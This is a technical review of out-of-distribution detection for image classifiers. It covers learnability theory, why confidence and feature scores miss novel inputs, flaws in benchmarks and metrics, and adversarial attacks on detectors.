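Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), ask when an algorithm that sees only labelled ID data can learn to detect outliers at all. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. For a detector $h$ and a weight $\alpha$ on OOD inputs, the error is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

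Here $R^{\text{in}}$ counts ID inputs that the detector rejects or labels wrongly, and $R^{\text{out}}$ counts OOD inputs that it accepts. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error in a chosen family of detectors as the training set grows. The same rate of convergence must hold across the whole set of situations and for every $\alpha$.

A necessary condition is that, for every $\alpha$,

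$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Loosely, a single detector must be able to do as well as possible on ID and OOD inputs at the same time.

This condition usually fails when the two distributions overlap. Suppose half the ID pictures are sharp and half are blurred, and all the OOD pictures look just like the blurred ID ones. Accepting blurred pictures gives an error of $\alpha$, because every OOD picture gets through. Rejecting them gives an error of $(1-\alpha)/2$, because half the ID pictures are lost. Rejecting is better only if $\alpha$ is above one third. The training data are the same whether $\alpha$ is above or below that threshold, so no algorithm can learn from them which to do. If the set of situations includes every possible pair of distributions, detection is unlearnable for any family of detectors that offers a real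 choice between accepting and rejecting.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for AUROC, even though it doesn't depend on the share of outliers. Suppose the ID data include both blurred and dark pictures. In one deployment all the outliers look like the blurred pictures, and in another they all look like the dark ones. The ID data are the same in both deployments, but the best ranking puts blurred pictures last in the first and dark pictures last in the second.

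Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over the full set of non-overlapping pairs if the detectors have limited capacity (a finite VC dimension), can accept infinitely many inputs, and include at least one that rejects any given input. Limited capacity normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but here it is an obstacle, roughly because outliers may lie in any gap in the ID data, and a limited family of detectors can't fit a boundary around every possible arrangement of gaps.

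For fully connected networks, and for detectors that apply MSP, ODIN or energy to them, some architecture makes detection across non-overlapping pairs learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the result has little practical value. The CIFAR-10 format allows $256^{3072}$ possible images, and with a single ID class the family of detectors has to contain nearly every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected.

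More useful results come from restricting the situations:

- If there are finitely many possible ID distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, one detector is nearly optimal on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. This result also requires the inputs to be bounded.
- If the ID and OOD data together cover a known region with a density that is neither too high nor too low anywhere, detection is learnable, provided that the family has limited capacity and contains a perfect detector for each situation. Outliers must then occur wherever ID data do not, so the algorithm in effect knows where to expect them.
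- If a gap of at least some fixed size separates ID from OOD inputs, detection is learnable with a suitable family. For bounded inputs and a learnable ID classification task, the nearest-neighbour detector succeeds given enough data.

The required gap formalizes the idea of far-OOD data. Near-OOD data may overlap with the ID data, and Fang and colleagues do not establish when detecting near-OOD data is feasible.

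Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. Fang and colleagues require one rate of learning for all situations. If the amount of data needed may vary between situations, several of the negative results become positive. This relaxation is fair because engineers face only one situation, but they don't know which one, so they may not know whether they have enough data. Extra ID data also doesn't help in the example of the blurred pictures, where the inputs themselves are indistinguishable.

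### Why a classifier may not represent novelty

The theorems concern what any algorithm can learn from ID data. Li and colleagues make a more specific argument, that training a classifier discards information a detector needs:

1. Training on ID classes favours features that separate those classes from one another.
2. The features that separate a new class from the known ones may be different, and the training loss gives the network no reason to learn them.
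3. Confidence and distance scores use only the features or the logits computed from them.
4. If a new object has the same features as a known class, no such score can detect it.
5. Even where the features do differ, the directions that matter depend on the OOD data, so a detector that has seen only ID data cannot know which directions to measure.
6. Confidence measures doubt about which known label is correct, and this can be high for ID inputs and low for OOD inputs.

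They conclude that these detectors answer the wrong questions, and that no change of score will fix this.

Steps 3 and 4 are hard to dispute. Steps 1 and 2 don't fully support the conclusion, because a network may still learn a feature that it has "no reason to learn". A feature learned to separate cats from trucks, such as fur, may also separate dogs from trucks. How often useful features are missing is an empirical question, which most of the paper's experiments address.

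Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Any feature that distinguishes cats from airplanes and trucks may well fit dogs too.

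### What larger networks miss

Training on three classes does little to make a network learn fine distinctions, so ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a fairer test. Li and colleagues took features from four networks trained on those classes and, for each OOD dataset, trained a linear classifier to tell ID features from OOD features. A real detector could not be trained this way because it would not have the OOD data. On difficult datasets, even this "oracle" failed to separate the two groups cleanly on new images.

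The oracle can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better, so they go too far in calling its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible. But the experiment does show that the features contain no simple signal that separates all the OOD images.

A further test supports step 5. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to between 32 and 256 directions, found with the help of the OOD data, raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD dataset did not carry over to others. In a small vision transformer, the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD, a carefully cleaned set of new classes, worsened detection on textures and iNaturalist. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also meant to discount uninformative directions, but they use only ID data. On the vision transformers, they improved little on the plain Mahalanobis distance or did worse.

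Evidence for step 6 comes from ImageNet pictures that human annotators had given several correct labels. These pictures are ID by any definition, but classifiers are less certain about them, and confidence scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, which are OOD, that the scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 models and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the maximum logit, energy and entropy were all above 60%.

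The evidence from language is less persuasive. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on a similar dataset based on image captions. Detectors using its confidence scores accepted 95% or more of the new inputs, no better than chance. But both datasets have the same task and possible answers, so this is covariate shift, and a user might well want the model to answer.

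### Ensembles and densities

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as ID data accumulate, even though OOD inputs can still occur. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to the features of a ResNet-18 for three classes. As they added training data, the range of plausible weights shrank and detection got worse, until it was close to a single model's.

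This is convincing for a last layer on fixed features, where enough data determine every weight, but less convincing for whole networks. Unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would settle how a model should label cats and dogs, yet many networks could label those pictures identically and still give different outputs for airplanes. Whether they do in practice depends on their architecture and training.

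For density models, a better fit to the ID data can make detection worse. Suppose ID values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct ID density has an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also gives very negative values a low density. A badly wrong model, with its mean moved far into the negative numbers, scores lower values as more likely to be ID and reaches 92.1%. It does better because the OOD values are shifted in the positive direction, which nobody could learn from the ID data.

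Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real features. They fitted Gaussians to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. The model's fit to the ID data grew progressively worse, while its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD steadily rose. In a separate test, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet could restore noisy pictures of textures it had never trained on, and it did very badly at detecting them as OOD.

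They add that a density may accurately reflect distinctions that don't matter. If a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but ten cat breeds and a thousand dog breeds, an exact model gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector meant to flag other animals should ignore this difference.

### How far the argument reaches

A score that measures something other than novelty can still help detect it, just as a fever is good evidence of infection even though a thermometer measures only temperature. The score's usefulness depends on how closely it correlates with novelty, which varies widely. The correlation is often good for far-OOD data, but poor for dogs shown to a network trained only on cats, airplanes and trucks.

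Larger models and broader training improve detection. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had an FPR95 of 84.6% for a ResNet-18 and 44.8% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision transformer pretrained on web images. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps, but object that progress is slow and incomplete, because on DINOv2 ViT-G/14's features the linear oracle fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC and the best real detector was well below the oracle.

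This improvement doesn't refute their argument, whose first premise is that a network learns only what separates its own classes. A network pretrained on a wide range of pictures has learned more than that. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC rose sharply for some whose pretraining included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures. Those models had already seen the supposedly unknown classes. Such pretraining is useful to an engineer, but the resulting benchmark score may not predict how the model handles something absent from its pretraining.

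The argument is also weaker when engineers know roughly what can go wrong. Images from a camera above a conveyor belt will include damaged parts, stray tools and sometimes hands, and the company can photograph examples of each. An extra class or outlier exposure is then sensible. Li and colleagues agree that an extra class can work when its examples represent the outliers the detector will encounter, but they doubt that this is realistic for driving, where the unfamiliar objects differ each time.

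They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability depends on the likelihood ratio, which requires a guess about what outliers look like. A better objective therefore still requires knowing or assuming something about the inputs to reject. For a car, engineers might assume that any unknown object will differ visibly from every known one, and the detector will fail on objects that do not.

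## What benchmarks measure and what they leave out

The OOD images in a benchmark also have to represent whatever a deployed detector will receive. Under the standard protocol, researchers train a classifier on one public dataset, take OOD images from other datasets, and report how well a score separates them from held-out ID images, usually as AUROC and FPR95. Researchers are free to choose the other datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the choices across more than 100 recent conference papers. Several papers used images with obvious resizing artefacts, which make detection trivial whatever the images show.

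### OpenOOD and its scores

OpenOOD v1.5 gives everyone the same datasets, splits and code. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The far-OOD images are MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, textures and Places365 scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

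For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are NINCO and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O, a selection from a large public photo collection. The table gives their AUROCs for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
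|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |

ASH is the best of these scores on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. On near-OOD data, nearest neighbours rank first for CIFAR-10 and last for ImageNet. On ImageNet, ViM beats MSP by 7 points on far-OOD images but trails it by 4 points on near-OOD images. A paper that tests only far-OOD data can therefore report a large improvement and miss a loss on near-OOD data.

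Averages within a group of datasets hide similar reversals. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists the far-OOD results for a ResNet-50 by dataset. The plain Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than MSP on textures (89.8% versus 82.4%) but a lower one on iNaturalist (63.7% versus 88.4%).

Newer models do much better, but the gap between near and far out-of-distribution data remains. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP to compare each image with the class names and with texts about things outside the known classes. Its AUROC was 96.7% on textures (far) and 84.2% on NINCO (near). Rozumnyi and colleagues reached 96.7% on NINCO using Mahalanobis++ with EVA02-L, a large classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but that pretraining may have covered some of NINCO's classes.

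Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores with EVA02-L on each of 15 OOD datasets. The lowest FPR95 on a dataset ranged from 1.2% for plant photographs to 65.0% for their own dataset, and seven scores were the best on at least one dataset. These figures are optimistic for a deployed system, because picking the best score for a dataset requires its OOD labels.

### ID objects in the OOD data

Some test images labelled OOD show a class the network was trained on. Suppose this is true of 200 images in an OOD test set of 1,000. A detector that rejects the 800 real outliers and treats the other 200 like any ID images accepts 95% of them, or 190 images, so its measured FPR95 is 19% when it should be zero. A worse detector that also rejected all 200 would get a better score.

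Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected samples from popular OOD datasets for ImageNet and found ID images among them. Their paper, *In or Out?* (2023), introduced a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, they checked every image by hand for ID objects.

Rozumnyi and colleagues pooled the cleaned samples from eleven older datasets, and the best score had an FPR95 of 12.2% on this pool. On the eleven full datasets, the best scores have an average FPR95 of 22.6%. Contamination probably explains part of this difference, but the pool also weights the datasets differently than the average does.

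ImageNet's validation images, which serve as the ID data, have the opposite fault, since some of them are OOD. An earlier relabelling project had assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of the 50,000 images. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators re-examine these with the help of reverse image search. The annotators found that 962 showed a known class and 655 showed something else, but they could not settle on a label for the remaining 980. The 655 OOD images make up 1.3% of the validation set, too few to change an AUROC much. They would matter more in a test of a detector meant to reject very few ID images, because each correct rejection of one would count as a false alarm.

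### New classes and new styles

An OOD dataset usually differs from the ID data in more than its classes. Its photographs may come from another website or have a different resolution or framing, and a detector can score well by responding to those differences. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem. Its 31,807 images come from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those in the 1,000 training classes.

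Yang and colleagues compared a dataset of new classes with ImageNet-R, which shows known ImageNet classes in other styles. They grouped the images in both datasets by their distance from the nearest ImageNet image, measured with a network trained on separate data. At similar distances, the detectors energy, ViM and ReAct separated the restyled known classes from ordinary ImageNet images better than they separated the new classes. The detectors also responded strongly to covariate shift when attached to untrained networks, which cannot have learned any classes.

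In one example, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's label did not change, but the photograph's rank fell by 38% when scored by ViM and by 40% when scored by ReAct. On ImageNet-OOD, newer detectors improved very little over MSP.

To avoid ambiguous labels in ImageNet-OOD, Yang and colleagues excluded every class under "organism" in ImageNet's hierarchy. This leaves out unfamiliar dog breeds and other new animals, which are some of the hardest cases for a real classifier. By contrast, more than half of the 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as another breed or a nearly identical instrument. This difference is probably one reason EVA02-L's best FPR95 was 65.0% on those images and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD.

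In OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting, detectors must also accept corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of ImageNet classes. MSP's AUROC on near-OOD data fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other detectors also lost more than 10 points. But the ResNet-50 classifier labeled only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution test set correctly, so a safety monitor may have good reason to reject many of these images.

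### Settings tuned on test outliers

Many detectors have adjustable settings, and early papers often tuned them on images from the same OOD datasets they used to report results, as in ODIN's 2017 experiments. OpenOOD instead tunes on separate validation images with other classes. With this procedure, ODIN had AUROCs of 82.9% on near-OOD and 88.0% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, both below MSP. The networks and datasets also differ from those of 2017, so the change in tuning may not fully explain ODIN's results.

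Holding back some images from an OOD dataset doesn't fully solve the problem. A detector fitted on half of the SVHN digits may learn to recognise SVHN and then do very well on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured this effect by fitting each detector in two ways. They fitted it either on part of the OOD dataset used for testing, as researchers usually do, or only on other OOD datasets. The test images were the same in both cases. They used eleven ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures, and the table gives average AUROCs:

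| What the fit can adjust | ImageNet, same dataset | ImageNet, other datasets | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| One constant | 89.9% | 89.4% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Weights for 13 summaries of the class distances | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Weights for all the features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

Fitting weights to all the features appears to raise AUROC by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100, but on a dataset not used for fitting, it lowers AUROC by 6 points compared with no fitting.

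The number of adjustable weights explains little of the inflation, since adding many more to a network that reads the 13 summaries raised it only slightly. It matters more whether the fit's inputs show which class an image is near. For example, if most pictures in a plant dataset land near a few flower classes, a fit can learn to reject whatever lands there, which is useless for detecting unfamiliar machines. Lee and Kang tested this by giving the same linear method an image's distances to all the class means, either in class order or sorted by size. Sorting keeps the distances but removes the information about which class each belongs to, and it reduced the inflation on every network.

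The same objection applies in principle to OpenOOD's validation images, which come from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR and OpenImage-O for ImageNet. Both datasets also supply test images. But Lee and Kang found no inflated scores on either benchmark when they tuned a single constant on the designated validation set. The usual practice of tuning on this set therefore seems sound for detectors with one setting, but not for those that learn many weights from OOD data.

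### The network behind the detector

In OpenOOD's main results, every post-hoc detector tested on the full ImageNet uses the same ResNet-50. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept that architecture and the training data but varied the training method. They tested 21 detectors on 56 networks, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic images.

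More accurate classifiers were not always better detectors, though researchers have often assumed they are. Average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network. Most of the networks in that range had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Above 76.2%, AUROC declined slightly, with a rank correlation of only −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which narrows the spread of the top logits and makes ID and OOD images overlap more.

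They also attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of OOD data and 21% to the particular pairing of network and detector, far more than to either the network or the detector alone. In Zhang and colleagues' results, for example, a training method called RegMixup, which adds blended images, raised accuracy on a 200-class version of ImageNet from 86.4% to 87.3%. It also raised near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP, but lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH.

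ASH and ReAct got their best or nearly their best results on the standard network. This suggests that their designers, who probably developed them on such networks, fitted them to its activations. SCALE, a relative of ASH, still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.15 out of 21, but its results varied widely. Gram, which looks for abnormal correlations among the activations in many layers, had an average rank of 6.54 and varied much less. In OpenOOD's ImageNet results, however, Gram's AUROCs are only 61.7% on near-OOD data and 79.7% on far-OOD data, both below MSP's. Krumpl and colleagues' test sets of digits, clothing and synthetic images may favour Gram, which would partly explain its steadier results.

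### How many alarms are correct

AUROC summarizes performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, ODIN and energy have the same average AUROC on ImageNet's far-OOD data (89.5%), but their FPR95 values are 44.0% and 38.4%, respectively.

Neither metric depends on how common outliers are, which is convenient for comparing detectors but hides something an operator needs to know. Suppose 100,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 30%. The detector then catches 700 of the 1,000 outliers and also rejects 4,950 of the 99,000 ID inputs. Only about 12% of its 5,650 alarms are correct. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of outliers and $f$ is FPR95,

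$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{\pi(1-f)}{\pi(1-f) + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

Even if the detector caught every outlier, only 17% of its alarms would be correct, because the threshold would still produce 4,950 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct while the detector still catches 700 outliers, it could reject at most 0.7% of ID inputs. Results at thresholds that accept 99% or 99.9% of ID inputs would therefore be more informative for this use than FPR95.

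Benchmarks contain a much larger share of outliers. OpenOOD tests ImageNet detectors on 45,000 ID images and, from SSB-hard alone, 49,000 OOD images. With the same threshold and FPR95, 94% of the alarms on that mixture would be correct.

Setting the threshold to catch nearly all outliers can add many false alarms. *AOE* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 48.2% for MSP on CIFAR-10 with near-OOD data. The AUROC beside it matches OpenOOD's to the second decimal, so the FPR95 probably follows OpenOOD's convention and is the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers. If so, a detector with a respectable AUROC of 88% would catch 950 outliers among the same 100,000 inputs and raise about 47,700 false alarms.

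### Counting the classifier's errors

AUROC between ID and OOD images also does not account for whether the classifier labels the ID images correctly. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, MSP separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%. Its AUROC was only 67.7% for misclassified ID images, because MSP gives many of them low scores too. Gram's AUROC was 89.7% in both cases. Gram looks like the better OOD detector here, but it was no better than guessing at telling correct labels from wrong ones, while MSP had an AUROC of 84.8% on that task.

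Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer detectors, which had scored better on earlier benchmarks by accepting more misclassified in-distribution images rather than by detecting more new classes. That is an improvement for someone collecting examples of new classes, but not for someone who wants to catch wrong outputs.

Two metrics, AURC and AUGRC, count both kinds of failure. They rank all inputs from the highest score to the lowest and accept a growing share $c$ of them, called the coverage. A failure is an accepted input that the classifier mislabels, and every accepted input from a new class is one. If $e(c)$ is the number of accepted failures divided by the number of all inputs, then

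$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 \frac{e(c)}{c}\,dc, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 e(c)\,dc$$

AURC is the average error rate among accepted inputs, and AUGRC is the average share of all inputs that are accepted failures. Lower is better for both.

AURC can depend heavily on a few errors with very high scores. For example, a system's outputs on four inputs, ordered from the highest score to the lowest, might be right, wrong, right and wrong. As the system accepts one, two, three and then four inputs, the error rates among accepted inputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so AURC is their average, 0.33. AUGRC divides the number of accepted errors by all four inputs instead, which gives 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, with an average of 0.25. If the top two inputs trade places, AURC rises to 0.58, while AUGRC rises only to 0.31. Traub and colleagues introduced AUGRC to overcome limitations of AURC.

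For a large number of inputs without tied scores, AUGRC has a simple relation to AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = r(1-r)(1-A) + \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$$

Here $r$ is the share of inputs that would be failures if the system accepted everything, and $A$ is the AUROC between correct outputs and failures. For a given classifier and test set, $r$ is fixed, so AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC. Across different classifiers, AUGRC also favors classifiers that make fewer errors, which AUROC does not.

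Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both metrics in their comparison of 22 scores. Their ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 larger ones, and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by distances between CLIP features, separately for each ID dataset. SVHN, for instance, was at a middle distance from the CIFAR datasets but far from Tiny ImageNet. For each condition, they used statistical tests to find a top group of scores that were not distinguishable from the best one. The table lists scores that appeared often in these groups:

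| Task | Convolutional network (VGG-13) | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | GEN, MSP | GEN, MSP |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Feature residual, ViM |

CTM compares an image with typical members of the classes, fDBD uses the image's distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide combines the classifier's output with nearest neighbours. Kernel PCA fits a curved surface to the features of in-distribution images, and its reconstruction error measures how poorly that surface reproduces the features of a new image.

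Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images and tested the detection of ID errors separately, so the OOD rows don't count the classifier's errors on ID images. By the formula above, AUGRC then ranks the scores for each network and OOD dataset in the same order as an AUROC that excludes the misclassified images. Testing the two separately makes it easy to see that the best score changes between rows, but it doesn't identify the best single score for a system that must catch both OOD images and ID errors.

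The choice of metric had a limited effect on the results. The score that won under AUGRC was also in the top group under FPR95 in 83% of 48 conditions. FPR95 separated the scores less sharply, with an average of 4.1 in the top group against 2.5 under AUGRC. In some cases, the choice of distance groups mattered more than the choice of metric. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, eight scores tied for the top in the far group when distance was divided only into near and far. With a three-way division, one score led at mid distance and two tied at far.

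The OOD data included LSUN-resize, which Zhang and colleagues exclude from OpenOOD because of its resizing artefacts. Some of the wins at greater distances may therefore be partly due to these artefacts.

### Tests closer to use

Specialised benchmarks replace photographs of everyday objects with data from a particular job, but most still test detectors offline. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod et al., 2025) covers medical images, and one part of it uses MIDOG, a collection of tissue images divided into domains. One domain is the ID data, two are ID data with a covariate shift, and six are near-OOD. The far-OOD data include 29,675 image crops from 15 slides treated with a different stain. A detector therefore has to accept some differences within one collection and reject others, which is closer to a pathologist's problem than distinguishing tissue from textures.

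Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores perform best on OpenMIBOOD. They also cite an earlier medical study in which no score beat MSP across all sources of failure. These results need not conflict, because the earlier study counted the classifier's errors as failures, along with out-of-distribution images.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared how well detectors recognise encrypted internet traffic from applications the classifier has never seen, at several rejection rates. Raising the rate from 10% to 30% improved the detection of unknown traffic by up to 60%, while false detections could rise by less than 10%. The best detector also changed with the rate, so a ranking at one fixed threshold, such as the one used for FPR95, may not hold at the threshold a network operator chooses. A rejection rate of 30% may be acceptable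 if the system only labels rejected traffic as "other", but hardly if a person has to inspect every rejected connection.

Detectors can fail when the task changes, even on inputs that are obviously unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested three scores on a network that estimates age from face photographs, using pictures of textures and scenery as the OOD data. On scenery, energy had an AUROC of 63.7% and MSP had 39.7%, which is worse than guessing. On textures, MSP did better, with 58.4% compared with 45.3% for energy.

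## Adversarial shift: when someone chooses the input to pass the detector

Adversarial shift is a change that someone makes to the inputs so that the model or its detector errs. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on both OOD inputs and attacks, gives the examples of fraudulent payments and malicious files, whose makers alter them until they pass. The tissue slides, internet traffic and face photographs in the earlier tests, by contrast, came from sources unrelated to the detector.

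### Average and worst case

A benchmark measures how often a detector errs on inputs that nobody chose with the detector in mind. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, replace this average with the worst case around each input:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[s(x+\delta)<\tau]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{OOD}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[s(x+\delta)\ge\tau]\Big]$$

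Here $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of $\delta$. For images, this size is usually the largest change to any single pixel value. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Without the two maxima, the formula gives the ordinary error rate, averaged over ID and OOD inputs.

The two can differ greatly. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, so the image has up to about $10^{3780}$ altered versions. Suppose a detector rejects a photograph of a mailbox and all but one in a billion of its altered versions. A test with random noise would almost certainly find no error, but the mailbox counts as a complete failure under the formula.

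Nobody can check every version of an input, so researchers run an attack and count how often it succeeds. As Chen and colleagues note, this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. When an attack fails, the detector may be robust or the search may have been poor.

### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, wants and can change. An oblivious attacker tries only to control the classifier, while an adaptive attacker also designs the input to pass the detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, mainly study white-box attacks because a defence that works only while its design is secret relies on "security through obscurity". A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as the class probabilities that a commercial service returns, or develops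 the attack on a substitute model.

Even an oblivious attacker can defeat a confidence score. Making a classifier label a mailbox "stop sign" with high probability also raises the image's MSP, so, as Sehwag and colleagues point out, fooling the classifier and passing the detector amount to the same goal. A feature-based score may still catch an image that fools the classifier, because the image's features can be far from every class even when its logits look normal.

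Chen and colleagues illustrate the attacker's two goals with a self-driving car. If the attacker raises the detector's score for a mailbox, which is OOD, the detector accepts it, and the classifier may then label it "stop sign" and make the car brake. If the attacker lowers the score for a real stop sign, the detector rejects it, and the car may fail to stop. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, observe that some defences work against only one of these attacks, so a defence needs testing against both.

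A budget on changes to an ID image is meant to keep its correct label the same. An OOD image has no correct label to preserve, and the attacker can start from any picture, even random noise. Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a budget anyway. The attacker may need to preserve the content, for instance when trying to make a content-moderation service flag a picture that must stay harmless. A budget also lets researchers measure how close successful attacks lie to an ordinary OOD image.

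Neither reason applies to someone who puts up a home-made roadside sign, which can look like anything. Sehwag and colleagues therefore drop the budget in that case. But the sign must still work in varying light and from varying angles, so they include random changes of lighting, angle and size in the search.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), the attacker must change the image by at least a given amount, rather than at most, without changing the classifier's label. When the change is large enough, people can hardly recognise the object, but the classifier still assigns the original label with full confidence.

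### Adversarial examples and attacked OOD inputs

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out that "adversarial robustness" has two meanings. Some researchers attack the classifier with altered ID images and check whether the detector flags them. Others attack the detector itself. Karunanayake and colleagues call the second problem robust OOD detection, and use "unified robustness" for methods that handle both ordinary OOD inputs and attacks on the classifier.

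| Input before the attack | What the attacker wants | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (ID) | A wrong label | The label "stop sign"; some researchers also count rejection |
| Stop sign (ID) | Rejection | Acceptance |
| Mailbox (OOD) | Acceptance, often with a particular label | Rejection |

Researchers disagree about the top row. Lorenz and colleagues regard a detector as inadequate if it lets adversarial examples through. Chen and colleagues argue that a stop sign with an imperceptible change is still a stop sign and therefore in-distribution, so the detector should accept it and the classifier should label it correctly.

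Whether a detector should flag an altered sign, like a blurry photo of a dog, depends on what the system is for. A safety monitor should reject the sign if the classifier will mislabel it, but rejection is a false alarm if the classifier still labels it correctly. The same low rate of flagged images can therefore count as a failure in one paper and a success in another.

### Optimising the score

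Training computes how the loss changes with the network's weights and adjusts the weights. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels. Against a classifier, the attacker follows the gradient of the classification loss. Against a detector, as Karunanayake and colleagues explain, the gradient of the score takes its place. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs instead of descending:

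$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x s(x_t))\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is small, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. Changing the plus sign to a minus lowers the score. ODIN applies one such step to every input to improve detection, whereas an attacker applies many steps to a single input.

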